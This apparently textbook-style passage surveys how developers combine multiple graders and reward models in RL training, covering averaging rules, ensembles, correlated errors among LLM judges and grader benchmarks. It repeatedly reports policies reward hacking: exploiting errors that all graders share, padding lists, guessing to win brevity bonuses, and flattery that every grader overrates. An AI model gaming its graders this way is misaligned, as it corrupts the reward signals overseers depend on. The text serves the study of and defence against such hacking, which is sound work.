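### Noise, bias and what a developer can combine

Suppose k graders score the same condolence letter. Each score is the sum of the letter's true quality, a bias that all the graders share, and an error of the grader's own. If the graders' own errors are independent, average zero and have standard deviation s, then

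mean score = quality + shared bias + random error with standard deviation s ÷ √k

Four graders halve the random error and sixteen quarter it. No number of graders reduces the shared bias.

Averaging can make a shared bias more influential in training. Suppose the letters in a large group are equally good, half of them contain a stock phrase that every grader overrates by 0.1, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation, s, of 0.3. With one score per letter, the phrase raises a letter's score by about a third of the group's standard deviation. With eight scores averaged, it raises it by about 0.85 of the standard deviation, because averaging removes most of the noise. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so it pushes the policy towards the phrase about two and a half times as hard. Averaging strengthens the signal from real differences in quality in the same way.

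The main ways of combining graders remove different errors:

| What the developer combines | Errors that can average out | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated readings by one grader | Chance differences between its written analyses and scores | All its consistent preferences |
| Reward models fine-tuned with different random seeds | Accidents of fine-tuning, such as the order of the examples | Errors from the shared pretrained model and the preference data |
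| Reward models pretrained with different random seeds | Accidents of pretraining as well | Errors from the shared data |
| Graders from different model families | Preferences peculiar to one family | Preferences common to the families |
| Several output heads on one model | Differences between the heads | Errors in the network beneath them |

WARM, which Alexandre Ramé and colleagues published in 2024, averages the parameters of several fine-tuned reward models instead of their scores. The result is a single model that takes no more compute to run than one of the originals. The originals have to start from the same pretrained model, so averaging can reduce errors that arose by chance during fine-tuning, but not errors inherited from that model.

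When graders score different qualities, such as kindness and brevity, averaging their scores sets a trade-off between those qualities. It doesn't cancel errors, as averaging graders of the same quality can, because the scores should differ.

### Four rules and a worked example

Let r₁ to r_k be the graders' scores for one response. The common rules are

mean = (r₁ + … + r_k) ÷ k

median = the middle score

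minimum = the lowest score

penalised mean = mean − λ × variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets how heavily the rule penalises disagreement. Suppose three graders score two letters. Letter A is decent, while letter B is worse but uses a trick that fools two of the graders.

| | Letter A | Letter B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.70, 0.72, 0.68 | 0.95, 0.90, 0.30 | |
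| Mean | 0.700 | 0.717 | B |
| Median | 0.70 | 0.90 | B |
| Minimum | 0.68 | 0.30 | A |
| Mean − ½ × variance | 0.700 | 0.673 | A |

B's mean score is only 0.017 higher than A's, but if these two letters formed a GRPO group, B would still get an advantage of +1 and A −1. The median does worst here because it protects only against a minority of faulty graders, and most of these graders are faulty. The minimum gives B a low score as long as one grader detects the trick.

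If B also gets an undeserved high score from the third grader, so that its scores are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, it ranks first under all four rules. The variance of its scores is close to zero, so the penalty for disagreement barely lowers its reward.

The right λ depends on the scale of the scores. In the example, any λ above 0.19 makes A win. If the graders used a scale from 0 to 10, the means would be 10 times as large but the variances 100 times as large, so the same λ would penalise disagreement 10 times as heavily relative to the means. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by subtracting the standard deviation, which grows in proportion to the scores.

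### What caution costs

When one grader scores a letter much lower than the others do, the low score may be the mistake. Suppose letter C tells a moving story about the father. Two graders give it 0.90 and 0.92, but the third wrongly treats the story as irrelevant and gives the letter 0.40. The minimum ranks C far below the merely decent letter A. The mean minus half the variance still ranks C above A, by 0.711 to 0.700, but subtracting the full variance (λ = 1) puts A ahead. The scores for B and C follow nearly the same pattern, so no rule that uses only the scores can reliably reject the trick in B and keep the story in C. Training on the minimum also pushes the policy to avoid anything that even one grader scores low, which could make its letters bland.

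A consistently harsh grader causes problems when the reward is the minimum score, but not when it is the mean. If one of three graders takes 0.4 off every score, the mean falls equally for every response and GRPO's advantages don't change. The minimum, however, is nearly always that grader's score, so the other two have almost no effect.

This fault can go unnoticed in scalar reward models because their training determines only the differences between scores for the same prompt. One model may score all responses to a prompt around 5 and another around −2. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the median and minimum of the models' scores are then meaningless. They added a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero, which puts the models on a common scale.

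Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, prove that if even one member of a panel fails in a biased way, for example by flattering or by refusing to grade, the error in the panel's mean score has no upper limit, however large the panel. The error is limited if scores must fall between 0 and 1, since one grader in three can then move the mean by at most a third of a point. Acharya and colleagues recommend robust averages, which limit the influence of extreme scores, but find that the plain mean works best when the graders' errors are only harmless random noise.

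### Training against copies of a reward model

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of ensembles as a defence against reward hacking in language models. It followed the design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. This model labelled pairs of responses, and five much smaller reward models, differing only in their random seeds, trained on the same labelled data. In one version of the experiment, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

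They first tested the ensembles without training the policy. In this test, called best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses and the grader picks the one with the highest score. With n as high as 12,500, using an ensemble instead of a single reward model improved the final gold-standard score by up to about 30%, and by up to about 75% when some labels were wrong. The gold-standard score never turned downwards under the minimum or the penalised mean, but it did under the plain mean when the labels were noisy.

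Coste and colleagues then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy with PPO for 3,000 steps. The minimum and the penalised mean reduced reward hacking but didn't stop it by themselves. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of performance. A policy trained on a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 and performed much worse as a result.

The graders' disagreement during these runs helps explain the difference. With noisy labels, the variance among the five scores rose about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but only about 20% when the reward included a penalty for variance. Without the penalty, the policy moved towards responses that some of the graders overrated. Four graders did noticeably better than three, but a fifth added little. The benefit persisted when each reward model was nearly as large as the policy.

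This setup suited ensembles because randomly flipped labels don't favour any particular kind of response, so each reward model makes somewhat different mistakes in fitting them. But human preference data can contain consistent tendencies, such as the preference for lists that Bharadwaj and colleagues found, and every model in the ensemble can learn them.

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google trained reward models on human preferences. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. These models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. The largest, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4% on pairs of Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them each picked the best of 16 new summaries, they chose the same one 57% of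 the time if they shared a pretrained model and 40% if they didn't.

Ensembles did better when their members had different pretraining seeds than when they had only different fine-tuning seeds. When a single 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, its choice beat the starting policy's summary 85.3% of the time, as judged by a larger T5 reward model. An ensemble of five fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and one of five pretraining seeds raised it to 90.0%. The rule for combining scores mattered less than the choice of members. With five pretraining seeds, the mean did best, while the median reached 88.9% and the minimum 88.3%. More cautious rules helped only with the smaller reward models, and only slightly.

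The researchers trained policies on the mean score with PPO and a weak KL penalty of 0.01. The next table shows the policies' average scores from the larger reward model, where higher is better.

| Size of each grader | One grader | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| 770 million | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

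Ensembles helped at every size, but the smallest graders still did poorly when combined. With five graders of that size, each pretrained from a different seed, the policy scored −0.34 under a penalty of 0.03 and even lower when the penalty was weakened to 0.01. Increasing the size of a single grader from 220 to 770 million parameters helped far more than combining five small ones.

Eisenstein and colleagues also found habits that the ensembles failed to prevent because every member rewarded them. In the preference data for helpful conversation, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. After training on an ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were. Policies trained on summary quality doubled the length of their summaries and of the passages they copied from the original post. Policies trained on factual accuracy wrote short summaries with few numbers,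 which left less to get wrong.

The researchers suggest that disagreement among reward models is useful for borderline responses, but that the models can all be wrong in the same direction about responses far from their training data, which training can lead the policy to produce. The T5 reference reward model, trained on the same preference data as the graders, had a similar weakness and detected less reward hacking than a prompted model that had not been trained on that data.

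### What averaging can guarantee

A theorem by Monteiro Paes and colleagues explains why averaging graders helps and why some habits survive it. Suppose a developer draws n reward models at random from the same training procedure, averages their scores and trains a policy optimally under a KL penalty. As n grows, the policy's true reward approaches that of a policy trained on the average of all the reward models the procedure could produce. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many reward models.

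If the reward models' errors average zero for every response, this process ends with the best policy possible under the penalty. But if the procedure tends to produce reward models that overrate lists, the policy converges on writing too many lists, and adding more graders only makes that outcome more certain.

Even if the graders' errors are unbiased, the theorem guarantees little for a panel of three or five. Its bound includes a constant that can be as large as e^(2M ÷ β) ÷ β, where M is the largest possible score and β is the strength of the KL penalty. With scores from 0 to 1 and β at 0.1, that is about 5 billion. This is a worst case, and the paper has no ensemble experiments to show how much smaller the constant is in practice. The theorem also applies only to the mean of the graders' scores.

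### Panels of different models

Pretraining several models from different seeds is expensive, but a developer can get some of the same variety by prompting models from several companies. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) compared a panel of three small models (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) with GPT-4 as graders of finished answers. They did not train a policy on the panel's grades.

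In most of the tests, graders judged whether an answer to a factual question contained the reference answer. The panel's majority verdict agreed with human annotators more closely than GPT-4's did on three sets of questions, with kappas of 0.763, 0.906 and 0.867 against 0.627, 0.841 and 0.830. On the third set, Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel, at 0.873. But the panel did well on every test, whereas the best single grader changed from test to test.

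GPT-4 did worse partly because of its prompt. When the researchers told it not to overthink the comparison, its kappa on the first set rose from 0.627 to 0.725. It makes sense, then, to try a better prompt before adding more graders.

The panel also reduced favouritism. On two sets of harder questions, Verga and colleagues compared the accuracy each grader assigned to various models with the accuracy people assigned. The panel's differences from people's figures had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5. On one of these sets, every model received its highest marks from itself. On open-ended requests from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second, although people's votes put it fourth. The panel's scores for the models correlated with people's at 0.917, compared with 0.817 for GPT-4's.

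Checking an answer against a reference says little about judging style, however, where the families share a taste for model-written prose.

### Asking the same grader several times

A developer with only one good grader can have it score each response several times and average the scores. *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2* (Lail, 2026) tested this by having GPT-5.4 write a short explanation and a score from 1 to 10 for each of four responses, only one of which was correct. The correct response received the highest score in 71.7% of cases when each response was scored once, and in 81.5% when eight scores were averaged. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved similarly, from 72.3% to 82.7%.

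Much of the gain came from breaking ties, which the benchmark counts as errors. Ties fell from 20.4% of cases to 4.5%, while correct choices rose by 9.8 points, so outright wrong choices must have risen from 7.9% to 14.0%. The extra readings settled ties correctly somewhat more often than not, but did little to correct cases where the grader had already preferred the wrong answer. Lail describes the effect as controlling noise rather than adding new judgment.

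Breaking ties correctly six times in ten still has some value in GRPO. The expected score, which is computed from the grader's token probabilities, can break ties with a single reading. Repeated readings don't require those probabilities, and they sample several explanations.

Disagreement between readings turned out to be a poor guide to error. A randomly chosen wrong judgement has more variable scores than a randomly chosen right one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A grader that consistently overrates flattery, for example, will overrate it in all eight readings, so the error will not show up as disagreement. The penalised mean is therefore likely to gain little from repeated readings.

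Lail's test covers factual accuracy, relevance, mathematics, exact instructions and safety, but has no category for style or tone. Like Verga's, it used only finished responses.

### When the graders measure different things

A developer who wants condolence letters to be kind and brief might average a kindness score and a brevity score. Even if both scores are accurate, training can favor brevity over kindness, because brevity is much easier to achieve. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem using rewards that a program can check, which rules out grader error as the cause.

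Suppose a policy can answer a mathematics problem in two ways. A careful solution is correct 60% of the time but never short, while a bare guess is always short but never correct. If correctness and brevity each earn 1 point and the reward is their average, careful solutions earn 0.3 on average and guesses earn 0.5, so training favours guessing. Li and colleagues prove, for a simplified policy with these two options, that GRPO converges to the easier behaviour under any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit when only one is earned. This holds even if the policy initially produces careful solutions more often.

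They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on hard mathematics problems, with a bonus for answers under 200 tokens. The table gives the share of test problems the model solved in at least one of four attempts.

| Reward | Problems solved | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.6% | 497 |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Average of correctness and brevity | 22.0% | 9 |
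| 90% correctness, 10% brevity | 21.3% | 9 |
| Minimum of the two | 21.9% | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if the answer is correct | 58.1% | 175 |

With the first three combined rewards, the policy learned to write only the answer, without any working. Taking the minimum of the graders' scores failed because a correct but long solution received no reward, so a lucky guess scored higher than a carefully worked solution.

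Reducing brevity's weight to 10% failed because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. When no response in a group is correct, long responses get a reward of 0 and short ones get 0.1. The division turns that small bonus into a full-sized advantage, just as it did for the letter with bullet points. In another experiment, which rewarded negative answers instead of short ones, the same weighting worked for the 4-billion-parameter model. A 1.7-billion-parameter model eventually gave almost only negative answers at every weight the researchers tried.

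The last row of the table uses a gate:

reward = C × (1 + λB) ÷ (1 + λ)

C is 1 if the answer is correct, and B is 1 if it is short. With λ at 1, a short correct answer earns 1, a long correct answer earns 0.5, and a wrong answer earns 0 even if it is short. The policy trained with this reward solved nearly as many problems as one trained on correctness alone and used 44% fewer tokens. Huang and colleagues' veto criteria for rubrics work similarly.

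A gate needs one reward that takes priority. Li and colleagues choose it by training briefly on each reward alone and selecting the one that moves the policy least from its starting point, reasoning that large shifts tend to come from shortcuts. This method picked correctness in every test. For letters, the developer would probably want kindness to take priority, and a model would have to grade it. A gate stops the policy from trading kindness for brevity, but it doesn't stop the policy from learning to fool the kindness grader.

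### Paying for several graders

Using several graders multiplies the computation that grading takes, which is already high. Three reasoning graders like the one in Liu and colleagues' experiments would need 96 processors to keep pace with a policy that trains on 32. A run that produces a million responses needs eight million gradings if each response is graded eight times.

Small graders can make it affordable to combine several scores. At 2024 prices, Verga and colleagues' panel cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4. Lail found that eight readings by GPT-5.4 mini were 79.2% accurate, compared with 71.7% for one reading by the full model, and cost 1.2 times as much. Eight readings by the full model cost only five times as much as one because the service charges for the prompt once. Three readings gave about 70% of the gain from eight. The study's best result, 85.8%, came from another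 small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with eight readings and a one-sentence criterion suited to the type of task. Lail also tried requesting extra readings only when the first scores varied, but using the smaller model eight times was cheaper and more accurate.

The scalar reward models in an ensemble can share most of their network. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, put three output heads on one 1.3-billion-parameter model and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward. In PPO training, this took less memory and time than three separate reward models and worked about as well, as measured by a 6.7-billion-parameter gold-standard model. Both designs led to less reward hacking than a single reward model. The comparison used only three members per ensemble, and Coste and colleagues had found a noticeable improvement with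 a fourth, so a larger ensemble of separate models might have done better than the heads.

Another option is to use the panel once, to label training data, and train a single reward model on the result. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on data that people and a group of language models selected and labelled together. It scored 86.5% on RewardBench 2, compared with 83.2% for the language models' combined verdicts. It also did better on a benchmark of human preferences, by 79.8% to 75.7%, though the group remained better at judging whether answers were correct. Grading then takes one pass through a small network. But the policy is again trained against a single grader, so the developer can no longer penalise disagreement between graders.

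## When graders share the same mistakes

Even graders from different companies make many of the same errors, and the more their errors overlap, the less each additional grader helps.

### Counting effective votes

Suppose k graders score the same letter, each with an error of variance σ². Let ρ be the average correlation between two graders' errors. It is 0 if knowing one grader's error doesn't help to predict another's, and 1 if the errors always match. The error that remains in the mean score has this variance:

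variance of the mean error = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ k]

Adding graders shrinks the second term in the brackets but leaves the first unchanged. Dividing σ² by this variance gives the number of independent graders whose average would be just as accurate:

effective votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × ρ]

Survey researchers use the same formula, because ten people from one household give less information about a city than ten strangers do. For nine graders with ρ = 0.391, the result is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. However many graders a developer adds, the result stays below 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

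| Graders | Effective votes, ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.391 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 32 | 32 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 5.0 | 2.6 |

Halving the correlation would therefore help a panel of nine more than adding any number of similar graders.

### Nine graders from seven families

The figure of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). Kohli gave the same questions to nine models from seven families, with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro among them. In two of the four tests, MNLI and SNLI, the grader reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations. A hundred people had answered each question in these three tests, and their most common answer counted as correct. The fourth used pairs of responses from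 RewardBench.

Kohli also simulated a panel whose members vote independently. Each simulated grader had the same error rate as its real counterpart at each difficulty level (easy, medium and hard).

| Test | Effective votes | Majority vote | Best single grader | Simulated independent vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
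| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel of nine graders scored 8 to 22 points lower on the language-inference tests, and 7 points lower on RewardBench, than it would have if the graders' errors were independent. It beat its best member only on MNLI, by 0.2 points. All nine graders were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI questions, while fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. For six of the nine graders, removing just that grader made the majority vote more accurate.

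Weighting the graders' votes differently helped little. Kohli tried giving accurate graders more weight and tried a standard method that estimates each grader's error rates from the votes alone. Neither closed more than 11% of the shortfall on any test. Weights designed to cancel correlated errors closed 21% of it on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI.

Most of this evidence comes from language-inference questions with human majority labels, a very different task from judging whether a letter sounds sincere. RewardBench is closer to grading and gave a similar figure, but each of its pairs has a definite right answer. Kohli also trained no policy, so we can't tell from the study what happens once a policy exploits the shared errors.

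Larger panels have the same problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, gave 32 models questions from the same three language-inference collections and found 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. They also compared how the panel's votes split with how 100 people's votes split, a measure that suits subjective questions better because it doesn't assume a single right answer. The panel came about as close to the human split as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would. On 1,000 online comments that people had rated for toxicity, a different panel of 32 models was worth 1.5 people.

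A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model on questions of fact. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4%. Kim (2026) found in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* that votes among three models beat the strongest of the three in fewer than 10% of combinations on each of three benchmarks.

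### Why different models err alike

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, two models that both missed a question gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among the wrong options. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. The mistakes of more accurate models were also more alike, even when the models came from different companies.

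Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend across 130 models, using a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They also found that graders favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Similarity still predicted higher grades after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

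Nobody has established why models converge. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests that they converge because companies train on much of the same web text, use human feedback that rewards similar behaviour, and build on similar architectures. Goel and colleagues found stronger convergence among instruction-tuned models, which fits the explanation based on human feedback. Their preliminary results also suggest that changing the architecture may not be enough to make models differ. Models' errors were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the convergence.

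Some of the measured similarity between models' mistakes may come from the answers or outcomes used to score them. If an answer key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer appears to make the same mistake, and this happens most often to accurate models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, but an event that nobody could have foreseen would give even independent forecasters similar errors.

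Evidence about open-ended writing is also less settled than the multiple-choice results. A 2025 paper described an "Artificial Hivemind" of models that give nearly the same answers to creative prompts. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that much of this similarity arises because the responses answer the same prompt. Some similarity remained after they accounted for that, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

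### What training can find

An average correlation can hide the errors that matter most in training. Suppose three graders each wrongly accept two of four bad letters. In one panel, all three graders accept the first letter, and a different grader accepts each of the others. In another panel, no grader accepts the first letter, and a different pair of graders accepts each of the others. The correlation between any two graders is zero in both panels. But a policy can earn full marks from every grader only in the first panel, by writing bad letters like the first one.

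Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that pairwise correlations can't determine how often all the models fail together. In tests of 67 models on mathematics problems, all 67 failed on the same 5.2% of problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. The estimate is rough because it is based on 17 problems.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse a search for high scores directly. A developer generates K responses to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest mean score. Each grader's score has three parts:

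score = quality + offset for the prompt + error for the response

The offset is the same for every candidate, so it can't change which one wins. The errors for individual responses can, and the search favours letters that the whole panel overrates. Apart from the offset, the winner's mean score exceeds its quality by an expected amount of at most

√(2 × v × ln K)

If errors follow a normal distribution, v is the variance of the mean error. Suppose each grader's error has a standard deviation of one point and there are 16 candidates. The limit is 2.4 points for one grader, 1.6 for nine graders with a correlation of 0.391, and 0.8 for nine independent graders. With 256 candidates, the limit for the nine correlated graders rises to 2.3, almost the 2.4 for one grader with 16 candidates. The expected loss in quality, compared with the best of the K candidates, is at most twice the limit.

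The guarantee assumes that all the graders' scores are on a common scale and that very large errors are no more common than v implies. If the search adapts to earlier scores, the second assumption must still hold after each change. Reinforcement learning makes this less likely, because each update makes overrated responses more common. Afrin and Shihab say that their result doesn't cover a policy that keeps changing in this way. The result gives a reason to expect trouble from shared errors, but it doesn't provide a safe limit for a training run.

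They also prove that the graders' scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If three graders all give a letter an 8, it may deserve the 8, or it may deserve a 5 and all three may have overrated it. To tell which, a developer needs either outside information about quality or an assumption about how the shared errors behave.

### Separating quality from shared taste

The method in *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) looks for patterns in many graders' scores. It assumes that the strongest shared pattern reflects quality and that weaker ones reflect habits such as favoring longer responses. It then estimates each response's quality without human labels.

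With panels of 11 to 20 small models, CARE's scores were closer to human ratings than a plain average on all six collections of scored texts, with 17% less error on average. (The paper's headline figure of 26.8% compares CARE with a majority vote on one collection, where CARE improved on the plain average by 9%.) The researchers also used an existing dataset in which GPT-4 had added emojis or decorative formatting to responses without changing their meaning. On a scale from 1 to 10, these additions moved the plain average by 0.51 points and CARE's score by 0.38. A fake citation moved the plain average by 0.33 points and CARE's score by 0.23.

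These results show that weighting can help more than Kohli's tests suggest. Kohli didn't test methods like CARE but expects them to face the same limit. Afrin and Shihab tested CARE with five reward models, each choosing among 32 answers to mathematics problems, and it did no better than the plain mean.

Training could also undermine the assumption behind CARE. If a policy's letters come to differ more in flattery than in quality, and all the graders reward flattery, the strongest shared pattern in the scores may reflect flattery. For such cases, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify which pattern reflects quality.

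### Where independence could come from

Choosing graders from different companies makes their errors only slightly less alike, even though their training data differ at least partly. In Kohli's MNLI test, errors had an average correlation of 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), came from different families. A panel with only the best model from each of the seven families had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the full panel of nine models. On a mix of benchmarks, Chen found correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them.

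Measuring how graders' errors correlate works better than relying on company names. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 models and replaced up to two that made much the same errors as the rest. The replacements were individually less accurate, ranking 15th or lower, but the panels became 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate. The researchers chose the replacements using the same questions they used to measure the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new questions. Chen also reports that a varied panel beat a highly correlated one of equal quality.

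Goel and colleagues found that a stronger model trained on a weaker model's labels improved more if the two had made different mistakes before training. The tasks had known answers, so this is only indirect evidence about rewards for style.

Changing the prompt is a limited way to keep graders from sharing mistakes. Li and colleagues reordered the answer options for one grader at a time. The grader's answers changed, but they were still more closely related to the other graders' errors than they would have been if the changes were independent. Asking all nine of Kohli's graders to reason before answering raised their average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Neither study tested the bigger change of giving each grader a different question, such as whether a letter sounds sincere or whether it contains a stock phrase.

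Giving graders different information could help even where varying the wording doesn't. If the family kept the father's illness private, a grader told this can flag a letter that mentions it, while a panel without that fact may approve the letter, however many graders it has. These studies didn't measure what happens when each grader on a panel has different information.

Programs have different weaknesses from language models. A word count can be a poor test of whether a letter is too long for its purpose, but polished prose doesn't change it. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write 30 small programs to assess qualities such as structure and readability, then added them to a panel one by one until the error on a validation set stopped falling. The best CARE panel used eight. Its error was 15.2% lower than a majority vote's, but that figure compares two ways of combining scores, so it doesn't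 show how much the programs contributed.

Human votes look like the best source of independence, though they are probably less independent than Kohli's estimate suggests. Kohli estimates that ten people provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the language-inference questions, about twice as many as the nine models. But Kohli draws each vote at random from all the answers to a question, so the estimate leaves out any habits that particular people carry from one question to the next.

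The formula for effective votes can be used to estimate how much one person could add to a panel of nine model graders with 2.18 effective votes. Suppose the person's errors are as large as a typical grader's but unrelated to the panel's. If the person counts as one vote in ten, the total rises only to 2.6. If the person's score gets 31% of the weight, the total rises to 3.2, more than any number of additional model graders could achieve. None of these studies measured such a mixed panel, and Kohli leaves open whether it would work. People can't grade a million responses, so in training they could score only a sample.

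An outside reference also makes errors. If it scores a letter too low, every grader appears to have overrated the letter, and the reference's error looks like one the graders share. Afrin and Shihab show that two references can correct for this if their errors are independent. They tried two reward models from different families. The models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank responses in opposite orders. Another model may therefore be a poor reference for open-ended prompts, where developers most need one.

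### What a panel still offers

A panel usually beats the average grader, even when it doesn't beat the best one. Kohli's nine graders averaged 67.5% accuracy on MNLI, compared with 72.0% for their majority vote. Verga and colleagues' panel had a similar advantage over single graders. This advantage is useful because a developer needs trusted labels to know which grader is best, and the best grader varies by task. In Kohli's tests, Qwen3-32B did best on MNLI, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on SNLI and RewardBench.

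Afrin and Shihab tested choosing answers by the mean score of five reward models. This picked a correct answer for 10.0% of problems, 2.8 points more than a single reward model did on average, though the gain is quite uncertain (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8 points). Only about 37% of the problems had a correct answer available to pick. Using the mean also reduced how far the chosen answer's score exceeded its quality.

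Disagreement still helps to identify doubtful cases. When Kohli's graders were unanimous on MNLI, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% when at least one dissented. A developer with a limited budget for human review should therefore start with the split votes. But the graders were unanimously wrong on 29 of the 319 questions where they all agreed, and if their errors had been independent, this would have almost never happened. Nobody had written those questions to fool the graders, whereas a policy trained against a panel may write many more responses that every member wrongly approves. Human review therefore needs to cover some unanimous verdicts too.

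## Testing a grader before and during training

The usual test of a grader, whether a single model or a panel, is to show it responses that people have compared and count how often it makes the same choice. *RewardBench* (2024) turned this into a public benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies.

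### What RewardBench 2 measures

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them from unpublished conversations with real users. Five of its six domains cover factual accuracy, following exact instructions (such as answering without the letter u), mathematics, safety and relevance to the question. In these five, the grader scores four responses and succeeds if it gives the only good one the highest score, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

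The sixth domain, Ties, contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A grader does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and gives the right ones similar scores. Similar scores matter because GRPO could amplify a preference among right answers.

None of the benchmark's domains covers tone. Because preferences are subjective, Malik and colleagues chose responses that are clearly right or wrong, so a grader could get a perfect score and still misjudge the tone of a condolence letter.

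In mid-2025, a version of Skywork-Reward-V2 led the benchmark with 84.1%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro (79.5%) and Claude Opus 4 (76.5%). *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) covers the same experiments as Lail's study of repeated readings, whose best result was 85.8% without the Ties domain, and adds results for each domain. GPT-5.4 did worst on exact instructions, where it picked the right response 34.0% of the time with a single reading. Averaging eight readings raised this to 48.8%.

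*OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for graders of computer-use agents, describes about 90% accuracy as a common working threshold for a training reward. The best grader it tested, Claude Opus 4.8, reached 89.7%. But meeting such a threshold doesn't guarantee a good policy. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the grader that agreed best with the gold standard still led to ordinary reward hacking.

Malik and colleagues also checked whether a grader's score on their benchmark predicts how useful it is. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven other tests. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was 0.87, although six of the seven tests had checkable answers.

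The scores were much less useful for predicting training results. When the researchers trained policies with PPO on 17 of the reward models, low scores did identify the poor ones, but models scoring from 49.8% to 68.5% produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring models hardly helped, because they started from a different model than the policy did. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top grader's training method to their own model instead of using the finished grader. Meta's finding that a grader should train on the policy's own responses also suggests matching the grader to the policy.

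### When a good correlation hides bad choices

GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, but many tests of graders pool scores from different prompts. Suppose two condolence letters written for one prompt deserve scores of 8 and 9, and two poems written for another deserve 3 and 4. A grader gives the letters 9 and 8, and the poems 4 and 3. Its scores have a correlation of 0.92 with the deserved ones, because it correctly scores both letters well above both poems. But it gives the worse letter and the worse poem the higher score in each pair, so training would push the policy toward the worse response on both prompts.

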